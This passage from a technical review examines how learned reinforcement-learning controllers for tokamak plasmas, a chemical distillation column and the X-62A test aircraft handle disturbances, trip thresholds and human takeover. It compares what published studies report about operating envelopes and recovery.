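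Chatzidakis lists tests with changing power demand, extra sensor noise and a small false offset in a sensor. The offset is the most interesting test for a learned controller, because forecasts that start from a wrong reading may make an unsafe action look safe. The slides contain no recovery times for these tests, but Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well learned programs detect trouble.

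### Tokamak experiments

Fusion researchers have tested learned controllers on real machines for longer than reactor engineers have. A tokamak holds a plasma (an extremely hot, electrically charged gas) inside a ring of magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to control it.

The best-known experiment took place on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network entirely in simulation, then used it to send commands to 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller created each plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. In the first demonstration, the plasma's edge stayed within a centimetre of its target on average. The network later maintained several other plasma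 shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

During training, the researchers widened the range of simulated conditions by varying properties of the plasma that they could not know exactly, such as its electrical resistance. They also ended a simulated run when it reached conditions they wanted to avoid, including some in which they did not trust the simulator, and this taught the network to stay away from those conditions. That is sensible for an experiment in which the plasma shapes are planned, but it does not prepare the network for a fault that pushes the plasma into conditions where the simulator is not trusted.

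Two years later, Seo, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to avoid tearing instabilities on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. These instabilities break up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma. Their controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape. In training, it earned more reward for higher plasma pressure while the predicted risk of tearing was below a threshold, and was penalized when the risk went above it. The researchers trained the risk predictor on past DIII-D experiments, so the predictor and the controller could both respond wrongly to a new kind of instability.

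The later study *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) is more explicit about where its controllers should work. Each training run starts with different temperatures and with coil currents shifted by up to 100 amperes. According to the study, a controller is robust within the range set by this variation, and outside it still works but less precisely.

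That range is easy to confuse with a disturbance envelope. The researchers chose the range when they set up the training, whereas an envelope should come from what can happen to the machine. If a power-supply fault can shift a current by 300 amperes, the envelope should include that shift, even if training used shifts of only 100.

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers tested a framework called PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion machine. People set the goals and the software makes the split-second decisions. The number of experiments doesn't show how unfamiliar the plasmas were, so it is weak evidence about new transients.

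### Using thresholds to end a training run

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (October 2026) shows in detail how such limits affect a controller in simulation. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues trained a network to start up a plasma in a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma begins small and touches the inner wall. The controller has to raise the current, enlarge the plasma and detach it from the wall, so that the magnetic field directs escaping heat to a part of the machine called the divertor.

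A training run lasts 1.2 seconds unless a quantity crosses one of several thresholds. For example, the run ends early if the plasma current is more than 50 kiloamperes (kA) from its target, or if a point on the plasma's edge is more than 20 centimetres from where it should be. A run that ends early earns no further reward, so the researchers in effect used trip thresholds to teach the controller.

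Because a training run ends when it crosses a threshold, training contains almost nothing about what to do beyond that point. If a real disturbance pushed the plasma 25 centimetres off target, the network would have had no practice in bringing it back. The threshold also has little influence on decisions made long before the crossing. The network updates its commands every millisecond, and each later reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. A loss of reward 100 milliseconds ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 milliseconds ahead counts for under 1%. Adding gas can take hundreds of milliseconds to change the plasma's density, so an early mistake in adding it may have little effect on training.

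The reward matches a performance requirement better than most rewards do. It combines scores between 0 and 1, weighting each score r in proportion to e^(−5r), so that the worst score dominates. A plasma that scores 0.9 for current and 0.2 for shape gets about 0.22 overall, compared with 0.55 under a plain average, so the controller cannot make up for a badly wrong shape with a nearly perfect current. Robustness values work in a similar way.

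Adishchev and colleagues tested the trained network on 1,024 combinations of targets, spread evenly over the same ranges that they had used in training.

| Target current | Plasma detached from the wall | Still detached at 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 58% |

The reported success rate of 86% counts every run in which the plasma detached at all. For an operator who needs the plasma to stay detached, the success rate in the same runs is 58%, so the failure rate rises from 14% to 42%.

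Adishchev and colleagues think that many of the high-current targets are physically impossible without extra heating. They found that a run was likely to succeed if the plasma's target radius in centimetres exceeded 0.204 times the current in kA, minus 37.8. At 350 kA, the threshold is about 34 centimetres. This rule could define the edge of an operating envelope, but the researchers fitted it to the test results, so it needs to be checked with new tests. Those tests would also have to distinguish targets that no controller could reach from those that this one missed. In the Framatome study, the expert controller made it possible to tell the two apart.

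The EAST controller is for planning experiments on a computer, where a failed run only wastes time. On a real machine, suddenly losing the plasma can damage the walls, particularly in a large tokamak, so ending a run when it crosses a threshold is not always safe.

### A distillation column

In the longest industrial trial, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, ran the trial with the chemical company JSR. The column separates liquids by boiling and uses waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Operators had been adjusting its valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked on it.

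The engineers trained the controller on a simulator and compared its commands with past operating records before connecting it to the valves. It ran alongside the plant's ordinary control system and safety functions. ENEOS Materials, which took over this part of JSR's business, adopted the controller permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. The companies reported that it cut steam consumption by about 40% compared with manual control, and that the same trained model went back into service after a maintenance shutdown.

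The column faced real disturbances, since rain and snow can suddenly change the air temperature and upset it. Yokogawa reported that the product still met its standards. A year of operation on a real plant is stronger evidence about ordinary weather and wear than any of the simulated reactor studies. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar transients, because the engineers knew about the weather when they built the simulator and nobody deliberately introduced a disturbance that training had left out. Product quality is also an average over time, so a column could swing widely for ten minutes and still deliver an acceptable tank of product.

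The trial complicates one argument for trips. The learned controller replaced people, so handing over to a simpler automatic controller was hardly an option. The backup was an operator who knew how to set the valves, and operators who no longer set them every day may get worse at it.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, learned agents from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it for the first time. In September 2023, one flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The developers trained agents by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulated combat.

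Two safety pilots on board could take control from the agents. The aircraft's computer could also disconnect the agents' experimental software when the software exceeded set limits, with the pilots as the backup. The agents had to obey the flight rules that human pilots follow in training, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft.

DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is a better result than winning a dogfight would be, because it concerns the limits. But it covers only the pilots' interventions in those fights, not automatic disconnections across the 21 test flights.

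An opponent who is free to manoeuvre will produce sequences that did not occur in training, so the agents must have received some unfamiliar inputs. However, the aircraft was healthy and the team had planned the exercises. After the first flights, DARPA's program manager said the team had found some differences from simulation but no major problems. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This let them correct such differences quickly, but it also meant that no single controller built up a long safety record.

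### How the cases compare

Excluding Lim and colleagues' supervisor and PACMAN, there are 13 cases, six with simulated plants and seven involving real ones. Published accounts give numerical limits on the plant's deviation throughout a transient for only three of them, the two Framatome studies and the EAST simulation, all of which used simulated plants. The projects with real plants mostly had other kinds of target, such as a plasma shape, a product standard or a distance from another aircraft. As far as the published accounts show, none of the 13 projects set a time limit beforehand for the plant to recover from a given disturbance.

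Reports of trips and takeovers are almost as rare. The second Framatome study gives a takeover rate, and DARPA reported that no pilot took over during the dogfights. The EAST study counts plasmas that the controller failed to hold, which is the nearest equivalent for a simulation without a backup. For the distillation column, the number of times operators took back the valves in a year would tell us more about how the controller handles transients than the steam savings do.

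Only the second Framatome study deliberately withheld a class of transient and measured the result against a limit. Two others tested controllers beyond their training in some respect, the microreactor study with longer scenarios and the 2025 DIII-D study with conditions outside its chosen range. In both, the controllers still worked, though less accurately, whereas the Framatome networks mostly failed. The transients may explain this difference more than the controllers do. Feedback has time to correct an error during a long, slow change, but has little time during a reversal before the reactor passes its limit.
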